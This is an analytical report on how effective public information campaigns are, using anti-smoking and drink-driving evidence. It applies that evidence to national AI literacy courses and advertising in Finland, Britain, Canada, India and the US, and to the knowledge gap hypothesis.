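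Adding police enforcement probably did not make campaigns less effective. Many of the studies in the first group took place where enforcement was already heavy. In New Zealand, for example, police used speed cameras and compulsory breath tests, and the researchers used statistical models to subtract the effect of these measures. The review therefore doesn't compare advertising with and without enforcement. The studies in the second group were also weaker. The 14.6% rise comes from hospitals in Bangkok, where researchers began collecting data only after the campaign and the checkpoints had started.

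Yadav and Kobayashi also pooled seven studies and found no effect (a relative risk of 1.00, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.06). This is weaker evidence against campaigns than it looks, because the measures they had to use could miss a real effect. For a campaign in Maryland, they used fatal alcohol-related crashes as a share of all alcohol-related crashes. If the campaign had halved both, the share would have stayed the same. The older review they set out to update, by Elder and colleagues, had found a median fall of 13% in alcohol-related crashes. Enforcement probably helps, but the evidence for that comes mainly from studies of seat belts.

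### Tips From Former Smokers

Few campaigns have as much published about their costs and results as Tips. Its advertisements showed people living with the damage from smoking, such as a man with a hole in his throat where his larynx had been. About two-thirds of the first year's advertisements also gave the phone number of a free quitline, which helps people stop smoking.

The campaign cost $490.0 million between 2012 and 2018, in 2018 prices, according to Shrestha, Davis and colleagues in *Cost Effectiveness of the Tips From Former Smokers® Campaign*. Of this, $307.4 million went to television and radio and $44.4 million to evaluation. The total is $70 million a year, or about two dollars per smoker. The advertisements ran for three to seven months of each year, at an average of 1,200 rating points per quarter, which is equivalent to 80% of the audience seeing them 15 times.

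*Association Between the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign and Smoking Cessation* (Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues, 2020) estimated how many people quit smoking because of the campaign. In a national online panel, 9,653 smokers reported, one or more times each, whether they had tried to quit in the past three months. The amount of advertising varied between television markets and over time, so the researchers could test whether smokers made more attempts when and where there was more of it. They adjusted for age, income, education, health and other characteristics. With no advertising, 32.5% of smokers would have tried to quit in a given quarter, and 1,200 rating points of advertising raised that share by 3.9 percentage points.

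In 2012 there were about 43.5 million smokers and the campaign ran for one quarter, so multiplying 43.5 million by 3.9% gives 1.7 million extra attempts to quit. The table shows the results for all seven years.

| Outcome, 2012–2018 | Estimate | How the researchers got it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra quit attempts | 16.4 million | 3.9% of smokers for each quarter on air |
| Quits lasting six months | 1.19 million | 7.2% of attempts |
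| Quits lasting at least a year | 1.01 million | 15.3% of six-month quitters relapse |
| Quits lasting for life | 642,000 | 45.9% of six-month quitters eventually relapse |

The 16.4 million figure counts attempts, so a smoker who tried in three different years counts three times. The campaign cost about $490 for each quit that lasted a year and $760 for each that lasted for life. For the campaign's first year alone, *A Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of the First Federally Funded Antismoking Campaign* (2015) puts the cost at about $480 per quitter. These figures exclude the medicines and counselling people used in trying to quit, which Shrestha and colleagues put at $3.2 billion, more than six times the cost of the campaign. They estimate that the campaign still saved the health system $7.3 billion overall, though they did not count the cost of treating people who live longer because they quit.

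The first step of the calculation, from advertising to quit attempts, is well supported. Smokers in markets that got more advertising might already have been readier to quit, but the 2013 experiment assigned the extra advertising at random. Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues' fitted curve implies that increasing advertising from 800 to 2,400 rating points should raise the quit-attempt rate by about 2.4 percentage points. The experiment found an increase of 3.9 points, so the curve doesn't seem to overestimate the effect. *Evidence of the Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign* (Davis, Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues, 2019) also found more quit attempts with more advertising in a separate national health survey.

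Estimates of how many quit attempts lead to lasting quits are much less certain. The earlier paper *Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign on Population-Level Smoking Cessation* (Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues, 2018), which covered 2012–2015, assumed that 5.7% of attempts succeed for six months, which gave 522,000 quits. With the later figure of 7.2%, the estimate for the same four years is 599,000.

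Both papers also assume that attempts prompted by an advertisement succeed as often as any others, but data from 23 state quitlines in 2012, summarised in *Cessation Outcomes Among Quitline Callers in Three States*, suggest that they don't. Calls rose by 89% during the campaign, but the number of callers who reported seven days without smoking rose by only 22%. The additional callers thus seem to have succeeded about a quarter as often as the usual ones, perhaps because they were less determined or because busy quitlines gave them less help. If the same were true of all attempts that the campaign prompted, the million year-long quits would shrink to about 250,000, at a cost of about $2,000 each, which is still cheap for something that adds years to a life. Most of the evaluators had an interest in the result, since they worked for the CDC office that ran the campaign or for RTI International,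 a research institute that evaluated it.

The Tips From Former Smokers campaign had heavy exposure for years and asked for one specific action, a phone call. Davis, Alexander and colleagues (2015) estimated in *The Dose–Response Relationship Between Tobacco Education Advertising and Calls to Quitlines* that every 100 additional rating points for advertisements with the quitline number brought 89 more calls a week in a typical area code. A service was in place to take those calls, and tobacco taxes and smoking bans also discouraged smoking. The only condition the campaign may not have met was novelty, because smokers had heard for decades that smoking kills, though many may not have known what life after throat cancer looks like.

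The campaign went off the air around September 2025, after the government had laid off staff in the CDC's smoking office. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Efforts to help smokers quit stall under Trump* (2026) reports that an organisation running quitlines in 19 states received 25% fewer calls in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. State programmes had lost federal money too, so the missing advertisements may not explain the whole drop in calls. The adult smoking rate kept falling, to 9% in 2025 according to Fortune (2026), but the advertisements ran for much of that year.

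### Whether audience research helps

Nearly every handbook advises planners to study their audience and test their messages before launching a campaign, as do Wakefield and colleagues. Yet in the 2016 meta-analysis by Anker and colleagues, campaigns without such research appeared to do better than those with it.

One possible reason is that planners do more research when they expect trouble. In an invented example, research adds one percentage point to every campaign's effect, raising it from 8 points to 9 on easy topics and from 2 to 3 on hard ones. If planners do research for one in five of the easy campaigns and four in five of the hard ones, the campaigns with research average 4.2 points and those without average 6.8, so research looks harmful even though it helped every time.

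Poor reporting could have the same result, because a reviewer who finds no mention of audience research may wrongly record that there was none. Robinson and colleagues complain that the studies they reviewed said little about how much of this research had gone into a campaign. In their review, campaigns that described themselves as social marketing, which normally includes audience research, had a median gain of 9.6 points, compared with 6.8 for the rest, but the ranges overlap heavily.

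Anker and colleagues' finding is therefore a poor reason to skip the research, but it does show that nobody has established how much the research adds. A government could measure this cheaply by showing randomly chosen groups either a tested or an untested version of the same AI advertisement.

### Three possible AI messages

AI literacy is much broader than anything Tips tried to teach, and "understand AI" is not an action, so a campaign has to pick something narrower. The table compares three candidates: a rule against voice-imitation fraud ("If a caller asks for money, hang up and call back on a number you know"), advice to check a chatbot's medical answers with a professional, and a general explanation of how AI models work.

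| Condition | Scam rule | Checking medical answers | How models work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough exposure | Fits in a short advertisement | Fits, but people need the reminder while using the chatbot | Needs minutes of attention |
| New information | Yes, for people who don't know that voices can be imitated | Weak, since many chatbots already carry a similar warning | Yes, for many people |
| One specific action | Yes | Only if it says which answers to check, and with whom | No |
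| Service or product | A telephone and a saved number | A pharmacist, nurse or doctor who can answer soon | A free course |
| Law or enforcement | None, but banks could help | None | None |

The scam rule meets the most conditions. Its weak point is timing, because months may pass between the advertisement and the call, and the caller will try to create panic. The message should therefore name a trigger that is easy to recognize, such as any request for money. There is no obvious way to add enforcement, since governments won't fine people for believing a fake voice. Lawmakers could instead require banks to hold unusual payments for a few hours, and the advertisements could announce the delay, much as seat-belt campaigns announce police checks.

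"Check what a chatbot tells you about your health" sounds just as practical but is much harder to follow, because it applies to every health question, even whether to drink more water. People would be more likely to follow "Ask a pharmacist before you start, stop or change a medicine because of something a chatbot told you". This still depends on pharmacists having time to answer, and a successful campaign would leave them with less. If 10 million people ask a chatbot about a medicine each month and the campaign persuades an extra 4% to check the answer, pharmacists would get 400,000 more questions a month. The American quitlines had to handle a similar surge in 2012.

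A general explanation of how models work meets only one of the conditions fully. A 30-second advertisement could teach one sentence of it, for example that a chatbot writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, but viewers would not know what to do with that information. The explanation suits a mass-enrolment course better. An advertisement could still give viewers the specific action of enrolling in the course, as Tips did with calling the quitline.

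The strongest objection to campaigns that teach simple rules is that they don't produce literacy. Someone who calls back every suspicious caller is no better prepared for a fake investment video or a biased hiring system, while a person who understands how AI works might cope with all three. Teaching a separate rule for every danger would also be expensive. Tips cost about 28 cents a year for each American adult, and at that rate a country of 50 million adults would pay $14 million a year for one message and $140 million for ten. Mass advertising is therefore best kept for the few dangers that are common, harmful and preventable by a single act.

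### The short life of tips for spotting fakes

The advice to count fingers in AI images went out of date within a few years. Early AI image generators often drew hands with extra or misplaced fingers, so journalists and teachers advised people to look at the hands. The advice was good by the usual standards because it was new, specific and easy to follow. But it relied on a fault that developers were working to remove, and newer generators draw hands well.

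Outdated advice of this kind does harm because people also take normal hands as a sign that a picture is real. Suppose half the pictures someone examines are AI-made, 60% of those have faulty hands, and no real photographs do. A picture with normal hands then has a 29% chance of being fake, so the check is useful. If only 2% of AI pictures have faulty hands, the chance is 49%, almost the same as the 50% chance before checking, but someone who learned the tip when it worked will still feel reassured.

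Campaigns are poorly suited to advice that goes out of date quickly, because filming, testing and buying airtime take months, and the evidence on exposure supports repeating a message for years. In 2026 the CDC offered states $40 million to broadcast old Tips advertisements from its archive, which is reasonable because cigarettes do the same damage as in 2012. Advertisements telling people to spot AI-generated images by counting fingers would be useless by now. Replacing them with a new tip every year would cause another problem. Wakefield and colleagues list changes in official advice among the reasons why campaigns on diet and exercise have struggled to produce lasting change.

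Planners can avoid much of this by asking whether their advice would still work if the fakes were perfect. Unlike listening for a robotic tone, calling back on a known number would still work, because it doesn't require anyone to tell a real voice from an imitation.

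## National AI literacy programmes and whom they reach

Finland, Britain, Canada, India and the United States have all chosen to teach the public about AI through courses rather than advertising. The basic courses are free and take from under 20 minutes to about 60 hours.

| Programme | Content | Length | Target | Count so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements of AI (Finland and over 20 other countries) | How AI works, its uses, its effects on society | 30 to 60 hours | 1% of Finns, at first | Over 2 million registrations worldwide |
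| AI Skills Boost (UK) | Using AI tools at work | From under 20 minutes | 10 million workers by 2030 | 1,001,147 completed courses by January 2026 |
| National AI Literacy Initiative (Canada) | Understanding, using and questioning AI | 90 minutes for the public, 3 hours for students | 1 million students, 50,000 teachers | Public course promised for December 2026 |
| YUVA AI for All (India) | What AI is, how it works, responsible use | Just over 4 hours | 1 million learners in a year | No figures at launch |
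| Make America AI-Ready (US) | Writing prompts, checking outputs, responsible use | 10 minutes a day for 7 days | None stated | No figures a week after launch |

A programme can count the people it reached, those who registered, those who finished or those who learned something, and each number is usually much smaller than the one before. The number of completed courses can exceed the number of people who finished, since one person can complete several.

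### Elements of AI

The University of Helsinki and the Finnish technology company Reaktor launched Elements of AI in 2018. The first goal was to educate 1% of the Finnish population, according to the University of Helsinki's *Elements of AI has introduced one million people to the basics*. The course consists of text and exercises, with no video, and needs no programming or advanced mathematics. Learners answer 25 questions, some multiple-choice and some in their own words, and mark each other's written answers.

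*Elements of AI*, by Heintz and Roos, gives the most detailed figures. Both are describing their own work, since Roos is the course's lead instructor and Heintz ran the Swedish university version. By May 2021, more than 680,000 people had started the course and more than 80,000 had finished it. Aschemann's *Open Online Course Elements of AI*, a page on an EU skills website updated in July 2026, puts registrations at more than 2 million. The table compares these numbers with populations of 5.5 million in Finland, 10.4 million in Sweden and about 8 billion worldwide.

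| Group | People | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Original goal for Finland | 55,000 | 1% of Finns |
| Registered for the Swedish version by 2021 | 33,184 | 0.32% of Swedes |
| Finished the Swedish version | About 6,400 | 0.06% of Swedes |
| Earned Swedish university credits for it | Almost 3,000 | 0.03% of Swedes |
| Started worldwide by May 2021 | 680,000 | 0.009% of the world |
| Finished worldwide by May 2021 | 80,000 | 0.001% of the world |
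| Registered worldwide by July 2026 | 2 million | 0.02% of the world |

Even if all 2 million registered users of Elements of AI lived in the EU, they would make up only 0.4% of its population. But the course is a success by the standards of free online courses. In Sweden 19.4% of those who registered finished, and worldwide 11.9% did. Heintz and Roos cite a study of every edX course that found an average completion rate of 3.1%.

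A course's apparent reach depends heavily on whether registrations or completions are counted. When the course had a million participants, the University of Helsinki announced that over a million people had "learned the basics" through it. At the 2021 completion rate, about 119,000 of them would have finished. People who stopped halfway may still have learned something, and anyone can read the material without registering, so the number of learners could be well above the number of finishers. Finland could have met its 1% goal with 55,000 registrations, but at the Swedish completion rate only about 10,700 people, or 0.2% of Finns, would have finished.

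An advertising campaign can teach far more people than a course can, but each of them learns much less. After Hong Kong's television campaign about antibiotics, the share of adults who knew the one fact it presented was 4 to 7 percentage points higher. A one-point gain among Sweden's roughly 8 million adults would be 80,000 people, more than twelve times as many as finished the course there, but they would have learned only one fact, whereas people who finished the course had worked through six chapters.

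How much the finishers learned is unclear. To get a certificate, they must complete at least 90% of the exercises and get at least half right, according to Aschemann. Nobody tests them at the start, so a programmer who already knew the material counts the same as a beginner who learned all of it. Students who want Swedish university credits also take a six-question test under their own name and need four points to pass. The test shows what they know at the end, but not how much of it they learned from the course. These students' course evaluations averaged 4.4 out of 5 in 2020, but evaluations measure satisfaction rather than learning.

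About 48% of those who registered for the university version in its first four terms completed it, compared with 19.4% for the online course. Many of the university registrants had already done most of the work, because people could finish the online course before registering, so we can't conclude from these rates that offering credits more than doubles completion.

About 40% of participants worldwide are women and about a quarter are over 45. Women are half the population, so they are under-represented, though Aschemann calls their share above average, presumably for a computing course. Roughly half of EU residents are over 45, so older people are clearly under-represented, at least by European standards. Among the Swedish university students, who needed a school-leaving qualification to enrol, 39% were women and the average age was 33, though the oldest was 83. None of these sources gives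 the education level of participants in the open course, so they don't show whether it reaches the people who know least.

A course like this can expand with little extra staff time. Once Heintz's university had automated most of the administration, a master's student working one day a week did much of the daily work, with some help from an assistant, an administrator and Heintz. Maintaining the course is harder. The Austrian version has lost its national partner, and its users now have to take the German one. The chapter titles Aschemann lists in 2026 cover search, machine learning and neural networks, but not chatbots, which few people had used when the course began.

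### Britain's AI Skills Boost

The British programme is meant to raise the use of AI at work. In January 2026 the UK government's *Free AI training for all* announced a target of training 10 million workers by 2030, nearly a third of the workforce. The shortest courses take under 20 minutes and teach people to use AI tools for drafting text, creating content and doing administrative tasks. Anyone who completes a course approved by Skills England, a public agency, receives a virtual badge.

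The programme's main result is 1,001,147 completed courses between June 2025 and January 2026. According to the UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), this total covers all AI courses from 11 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, at every level up to machine learning engineering. It includes courses taken by the companies' own employees, by their customers, and by civil servants under a training scheme called One Big Thing. The government doesn't break the total down by company or course, citing commercial sensitivity.

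The total is therefore a poor measure of progress towards 10 million workers. If each completion came from a different worker, the programme reached a tenth of its target in about seven months, and at that pace it would need another five years to reach the rest. If workers completed two courses each on average, it would need another eleven years. The pace may well rise, because the National Health Service and other large employers have since joined. Some of the million completions would also have happened without the programme, since companies such as Microsoft were already training their staff and customers in AI before it existed.

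Patel (2026), in *AI Skills Hub risks 'copy and paste of past failure'*, examined the programme's website, which lists more than 590 courses. The government had advertised free training for all, but about 60% of the courses cost money. Only four of the 137 courses from Microsoft, Google and Amazon do, and the full list includes master's degrees, which people would not generally expect to be free. A beginner still has to find the free courses among hundreds of others. Sue Pember of HOLEX, a network of adult education providers, told Patel that the site was hard to navigate and might exclude people who most need support.

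Patel also compares the site with the "skills toolkit", a list of free digital and numeracy courses that the Department for Education set up in 2020 for more than £1 million. The department counted website hits as registrations and, for some courses, counted anyone who looked at a page for three minutes as having completed the course. The statistics regulator raised concerns, the department stopped publishing the data, and the toolkit closed after two years. Nobody has shown that the new total contains similar errors, but outsiders can't check without a breakdown.

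Carmi, Duarte and colleagues (2026) write in *The Real Cost of the UK's 'Free AI Training for All'* that the site reportedly listed fake courses, discontinued courses, courses that did not apply to Britain and courses with mistakes about British law. They do not say how many, so these could be a few entries or a large part of the list. They also point out that all 14 foundation courses, the most prominent on the site, came from large US organisations and taught people to use those organisations' products. Several of the writers work for groups that promote a more critical kind of AI education and want the government to fund local organisations instead.

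Their main objection, which would apply even if every link worked, is that the courses train people to be better workers and consumers but leave out people's rights, how to negotiate over AI at work, and whether to use it at all. That is a serious gap by the Council of Europe's definition of AI literacy. The government could reply that it promised practical skills for work and that the companies already had the courses, the platforms and millions of users.

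The government's case is economic. Only 21% of British workers said they felt confident using AI at work, and in mid-2025 only one business in six used it. If 10 million workers each produced 1% more after training, the economy would gain over £7.5 billion a year, based on average output of about £77,000 per worker. The 1% is an assumption, and the government calls the figure "highly uncertain" and says it will monitor the returns.

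An extra £770 a year from each worker is a lot to expect of a 20-minute course. The government also cites research that British workers with AI skills earn 7.5% to 8% more than others in the same occupation, but a person with a beginner's badge may have little in common with those workers. Still, a course this short needs only a small effect to be worthwhile. Someone who works 1,600 hours a year and produces £77,000 produces about £16 in 20 minutes, so the course would make up for that lost output if it raised a year's output by just 0.02%. An effect that small wouldn't give Britain the productivity gain that ministers want.

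### New courses in Canada, India and the United States

Canada launched its National AI Literacy Initiative in September 2026 with the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative* (2026) describes separate courses for students, teachers and the general public. They cover how to assess AI output, recognise bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, and decide when to use AI. These courses are closer to the Council of Europe's idea of literacy than the British ones are, although the Canadian Teachers' Federation (2026) complained that the initiative puts adoption before safety.

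Community organisations were meant to offer the public course first and give feedback before it opened to everyone. In *Minister says Canada's national AI literacy training will go live next month* (Cole, 2026), the AI minister, Evan Solomon, promises a 90-minute version for "every single Canadian" in December, without naming a day. It does not appear to have opened by 5 December. The whole initiative costs C$13 million, or about 40 cents for each Canadian adult. If only the million students and 50,000 teachers took part, it would cost about C$12 a head. The government expects to "reach" these students and teachers, but it has set no target for how many should finish or what they should know afterwards.

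India's target is also a number of learners. The minister responsible for *YUVA AI for All* ("yuva" means youth) expected it to attract a million within a year. That would match the British total of completed courses, but it is only about 0.07% of India's population. The programme needs no technical background, and those who complete it get an official certificate. The government planned to offer it in 11 languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Tamil (India Empire, *Youth Ready AI*, 2026).

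The US Department of Labor launched Make America AI-Ready in March 2026 with Arist, an education technology company. People text the word "READY" to a short number and receive a daily lesson by text message for a week, so they don't need a laptop or an internet connection. Axios' *Labor Department launches AI literacy course* (2026) describes the course as aimed at Americans who are sceptical of AI, a group that voluntary courses normally struggle to attract. It isn't known how many of them have signed up. A week after the launch, GovCIO Media & Research's *DOL's AI-Ready Initiative Gains Early Traction with Nationwide Rollout* quoted an official on the "tremendous positive feedback" but gave no enrolment figures.

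Castleman, Hafferty and colleagues, in *Make America AI Ready*, reviewed all seven lessons for a Princeton University blog. They liked the text-message format and the repeated advice to check what AI produces. In one quiz question, a worker submits an AI-written report containing an invented statistic, and the correct answer is that the worker is responsible.

Castleman and colleagues' most serious criticism is that the lessons contradict each other about privacy. On the last day, users learn never to share medical records or income data with an AI tool, but earlier lessons encourage them to paste in their CV and monthly expenses and to enter medical symptoms to prepare for a doctor's appointment. The researchers recommend moving the privacy lesson forward and explaining what could go wrong rather than banning all sharing of personal information, which would make the tools much less useful.

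They also found the quizzes too easy. One question asks why AI states falsehoods confidently, and the wrong answers are that it "likes making things up to test you" and that its internet connection was slow. Users can pick the right answer without learning anything, and those who pick a wrong one get much the same reply. Better questions would let the department measure learning at almost no cost. It could write two sets of questions and give a random half of users one set on the first day and the other on the last, reversing the order for the other half. Comparing the first and last scores of people who finished would show how much they had learned, even if one set was harder.

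### Canada's advertisements about disinformation

None of the organisations running these courses has published a comparison of what the public knew before and after. The closest equivalent in government advertising is a pair of Canadian surveys about a campaign on online disinformation (deliberately spread falsehoods). The campaign's slogan was "If it raises your eyebrow, it should raise questions". Aiello's *Emotionally-triggering information online may be disinformation, cyberspy agency warns* reports that the advertisements appeared on podcasts and social media and told people to check facts before sharing.

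Communications Security Establishment Canada wanted at least 30% of the target audience for its online disinformation campaign to recall the advertisements, and it wanted understanding of disinformation to rise by 3% from its starting level. Its *2023-2024 Online Disinformation Advertising Campaign Evaluation Tool (ACET)* (2024) describes how a research company surveyed 1,000 adults online in December 2023 and another 1,000 in April 2024, for C$29,235. The document gives no results for recall or behaviour, but the design shows what the surveys could have found.

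The surveys were too small to test the second target reliably. The summary gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, but that is for all 2,000 people combined. The margin for a change between the two surveys is about 4.4 points. If the 3% target meant 3 percentage points and the campaign achieved exactly that, the surveys would detect a significant rise only about one time in four. To detect it four times in five, the agency would have needed about 4,400 people in each survey. At the same price per interview, that would have cost roughly C$127,000, which is not much for a campaign that spends more than a million on advertising.

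A bigger problem was that the questionnaire did not test whether people knew what disinformation is, which the campaign was supposed to teach them. It includes the definition. Respondents report whether they feel able to identify disinformation and how often they check facts, but they are not given true and false items to tell apart. Higher scores could therefore mean only that people felt more confident, as with self-rated AI literacy.

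The questions about recall and action are more useful. Respondents were asked whether they remembered the slogan, then shown the advertisements and asked whether they remembered those. Those who did were asked whether they had visited the campaign's website. The baseline questionnaire contains the same recall questions, so the agency could subtract the people who claimed to remember the advertisements before the new round ran. However, some of those people may have remembered correctly, since the campaign continued an earlier one.

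Even large changes would have been hard to attribute to the advertisements, because there was no comparison region and people could have learned about disinformation from the news during those four months. The sample was also better educated than the population. In the sample, 46% had a university qualification and 3% had no certificate, compared with 30% and 16% of the population. The company adjusted the results for age, sex and region, but this left the education imbalance almost unchanged. If graduates found the advertisements easier to understand, the surveys would have overstated the campaign's effect on the country.

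The same agency's advertisements about ransomware show that wide reach can lead to little action. According to the Communications Security Establishment's annual report for 2023–24, they appeared on screens over 49 million times and led to almost 49,000 website visits, or about one visit for every thousand appearances. People may have learned something without clicking, but these figures don't measure that.

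The flawed disinformation evaluation happened because Canada required its departments to evaluate any advertising campaign that spent C$1 million or more on media. The government has since raised the threshold to C$2 million, so fewer campaigns will have to be evaluated. The rule covers only advertising, so a C$13 million course could go unevaluated unless the government also advertised it heavily.

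### What the law requires

European law does not oblige governments to run national AI literacy programmes. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to do what they could to ensure that their staff and others operating the systems for them were sufficiently AI-literate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such training. Neither the original article nor the proposal required anyone to teach the general public. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the literacy provision is still about organisations.

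The *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act* (2025), a bill in the US Senate (S.1699), would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set up a national campaign on television, radio and the internet. The campaign would cover where people encounter AI, what it can and cannot do, what legal rights they have and how to detect AI-made media. It would also warn groups particularly exposed to AI-enabled fraud, such as older people. The campaign would last up to five years, with its materials updated every year.

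Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a bill to raise both awareness of AI and trust in it, according to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Raise Awareness, Boost Public Trust*. These aims may conflict, because Israelis who knew more about AI's role in society trusted generative AI less.

The bill's evaluation requirements appear stricter than those of any existing programme. The secretary would have to collect baseline data and report to Congress each year on the campaign's reach, people's engagement with it, their satisfaction and whether they had adopted good practices. The secretary could also measure knowledge but would not have to. Without a comparison group, the reports would have the same weakness as the Canadian surveys.

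The bill has made no visible progress. LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act*, a page on a legislation-tracking site, showed in June 2026 that the latest action was still the bill's referral to the Senate commerce committee on 8 May 2025. The American Institute of Physics's *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act of 2025* lists only the bill's introduction that day. An earlier version got as far as a committee report on 18 December 2024, according to GovInfo's *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act*, but that Congress ended about two weeks later without passing it. The current bill will also lapse unless it passes before 3 January 2027.

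Even if the bill became law, the campaign might be small, because the bill authorises no additional money. The Tips From Former Smokers campaign, with one main message for one group, cost about $70 million a year. The Commerce Department would have to use its existing budget to pay for a campaign that covers a much wider subject and is meant for the whole population.

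## Whether campaigns widen or narrow knowledge inequality

A national campaign can raise average knowledge of AI and still leave people with little schooling further behind everyone else. Communication researchers describe this risk in the knowledge gap hypothesis. Tichenor, Donohue and Olien proposed in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge* (1970) that when the mass media carry more information about a topic, people of higher socioeconomic status learn it faster than people of lower status. The gap between them therefore "tends to increase rather than decrease". They used education as their measure of status.

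Under the hypothesis, less educated people also learn, but more slowly. It applies to science and public affairs of general interest, and Tichenor and colleagues thought it might not hold for subjects that interest particular groups, such as sport or gardening. They also assumed that people forget nothing during the study period and that more coverage still teaches them something.

"Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge" (1970) gave five reasons why educated people would learn faster than people with less schooling. Educated people read difficult material more easily, and they already know more, which helps them notice and understand news on a topic. They know more people they might discuss it with. They more often choose to read about such topics, and they tend to accept and remember what fits their existing views. The fifth reason was that most science news at the time appeared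 in print, which educated people read more, and newspapers rarely repeated a story often enough for people with less schooling to become familiar with it.

### The original evidence

Tichenor and colleagues drew on four kinds of evidence, each with a weakness. One was a study of how fast two big news stories of 1964 spread, including Nikita Khrushchev's fall from power. Educated people heard sooner, and the gap in awareness grew over two days. The most striking figures come from polls that asked Americans whether they expected humans to reach the moon. Between 1949 and 1965, the share who expected it rose from under 20% to over 80% among the college-educated, but reached only 38% among people with no more than a grade-school education. But the wording varied between polls, and by 1965 the college group contained more young people. The researchers also counted the answer as knowledge, although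 it was a forecast.

During a newspaper strike in 1959, college-educated residents of a town without a paper answered an average of 0.44 more questions correctly than high-school graduates on an 11-question test of current events. In a nearby town that still had its paper, the difference was 1.08. That fits the knowledge gap hypothesis, since more educated people would learn more from a newspaper and so miss more without one. But the second town was smaller and better off, and nobody had tested either town before the strike.

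The fourth source was the researchers' own experiment, in which interviewers in Minneapolis and St Paul in 1968 asked a sample of 600 adults to read two science articles and say what they remembered. In all four comparisons, education predicted understanding better when the topic had often been on the front page. The largest difference was r = 0.28 against r = 0.12. But each correlation was based on only about 100 people, so chance could explain any of the four differences.

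### The arithmetic of a gap

Whether a gap has widened can depend on how researchers measure it. Suppose a campaign raises the share of graduates who know some fact about AI from 40% to 60%, and the share of everyone else from 20% to 30%. (These figures, like those in the next table, are invented.)

| Measure of the gap | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | 20 | 30 |
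| Graduates who know, relative to others who know | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Others who don't know, relative to graduates who don't | 1.33 | 1.75 |
| Correlation between education and knowledge, if half the people are graduates | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Everyone has gained. A critic could correctly say that the gap grew by half, and the ministry could correctly reply that graduates are still twice as likely to know the fact, as they were before the campaign.

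The right measure of a campaign depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. If it teaches that chatbots can be wrong about medicines, raising the share of less educated people who know this from 20% to 30% protects more of them, regardless of what graduates do. With fraud, the knowledge gap itself may be harmful, because criminals who find that graduates hang up have a reason to call other people more.

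A gap can also widen for a while and then close. Nobody can learn a fact twice, so the faster group eventually runs short of people who still need to learn it. In the example, the campaign taught the fact to a third of the graduates who didn't know it and to an eighth of the others who didn't. If every further round of advertising had the same success rates, this would happen:

| Rounds of advertising | Graduates who know | Others who know | Gap in points |
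|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| 3 | 82% | 46% | 36 |
| 6 | 95% | 64% | 31 |
| 10 | 99% | 79% | 20 |
| 20 | 100% | 94% | 6 |

A study would confirm the knowledge gap hypothesis if it ended after three rounds but contradict it if it ended after twenty. A government that ran out of money after three rounds would leave the gap at its widest. Tichenor and colleagues expected that gaps would usually remain, because the media tend to lose interest in a topic before the gap closes. They thought the 1969 moon landing was probably an exception, since it left little doubt that humans could reach the moon.

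The ceiling applies to each fact separately. By the time nearly everyone knows that a computer can imitate a voice, educated people may have learned several other things about AI, and a survey limited to voice imitation will not detect the new gap. AI also changes so quickly that better-informed people always have something new to learn first.

### Two meta-analyses

*Revisiting the Knowledge Gap Hypothesis* (Hwang and Jeong, 2009) pooled 35 years of research and found a correlation of r = 0.28 between education and knowledge. In a population where half the people are highly educated and half know a given fact, that correlation means 64% of the more educated half know it, compared with 36% of the less educated half. The correlation is several times as large as the effect of a typical health campaign. But it was no larger in later measurements than in earlier ones, and no larger for heavily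 publicised issues than for obscure ones. The pooled studies therefore supported the existence of a knowledge gap, but not the claim that publicity widens it.

*What we do and don't know* (Lind and Boomgaarden, 2019) is a meta-analysis of studies published between 1966 and 2018, and it reached a different conclusion. It also found that educated people know more, but it found support for the idea that more media information widens the gap. Television did not change the gap, while using print and especially online media appeared to widen it. People choose their media, so the online result may partly reflect who reads news online and what they look for there. *Tracing Knowledge Gaps* (2025), which uses records of people's online activity, describes the hypothesis as demonstrated in numerous studies over 60 years, but the two meta-analyses together do not justify that much certainty.

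Part of the disagreement may arise because the correlation between education and knowledge can stay constant while the gap in percentage points grows. If r stays at 0.28 while the share of people who know a fact rises from 10% to 50%, the gap between two equally large education groups grows from 17 points to 28, but someone who looked only at correlations would report no change.

Cecilie Gaziano published a critique of the 2009 analysis. In *Response to "Notes on 'Revisiting the Knowledge Gap Hypothesis'"*, Hwang and Jeong (2010) took her main concern to be how they had tested the hypothesis, and began by clarifying it. The choice of test matters because the hypothesis is chiefly about how the knowledge gap on one topic changes as coverage grows. Comparing famous topics with obscure ones is a substitute for following one topic over time, and famous topics may differ in other ways, such as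 being easier. The 1970 paper had proposed both kinds of test, though.

The two analyses are more useful for showing when gaps are large. Hwang and Jeong found smaller gaps on health and science than on social and political affairs, and smaller ones on local or personal matters than on international ones. This is mildly encouraging for campaigns that give advice about a telephone call, and less so for those that teach how governments should regulate AI. The measured gap also depends on how researchers ask. *Knowledge Gap Research* (2010), a blog post about the analysis of 71 results from 46 studies, explains that the gap was smaller when respondents listed arguments and nobody judged their quality, and larger when answers had to be correct. An AI campaign that asks people for their views could therefore report a smaller gap than one that tests their knowledge.

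Lind and Boomgaarden found a link between education and knowledge only on politically uncontested topics. According to a rival "belief gap" hypothesis, people's politics predict their beliefs about contested topics better than their education does. AI's effect on jobs is contested, while how a chatbot produces text is not, for now. Education may therefore predict people's answers about how chatbots work much better than their answers about jobs.

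### The Dutch folic acid campaign

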